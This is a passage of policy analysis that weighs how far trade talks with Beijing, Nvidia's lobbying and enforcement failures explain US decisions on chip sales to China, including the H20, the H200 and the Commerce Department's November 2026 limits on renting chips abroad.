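Trade talks with Beijing explain the return of H20 sales in July better than any model release does, because Lutnick publicly linked the sales to the talks. The talks may also have helped the H200 gain approval, since Trump announced the approval together with Xi's positive response. But they cannot explain the limits on renting chips abroad that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that week, and China's foreign ministry complained that the limits violated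 agreements between the two countries, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

Lobbying explains the direction of many decisions better than their timing. The News International cites a report that Nvidia spent more than $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $500,000 the year before. It also says that the administration dropped its threat to restrict the H20 after Huang had dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. If so, the success was brief, because the government imposed the licence requirement in April 2025. Huang met Trump in December 2025, five days before the H200 approval. But Trump had reportedly also heard that Huawei's systems were comparable, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

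Enforcement failures best explain the rental limits. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued the new rule three days later, partly on instructions from Bessent's department. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, wrote that the Huang scandal had prompted the rule.

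The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, ten months before the scandal. In November Senator Cotton wrote that he had "warned the administration from the start" about smuggling and remote access, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Like R1, the scandal drew attention to a problem that the hawks already wanted to fix. The administration still supported selling China older chips. Four days after the rule came out, Bessent said that those sales needed no further restrictions, Broadband Breakfast reported.
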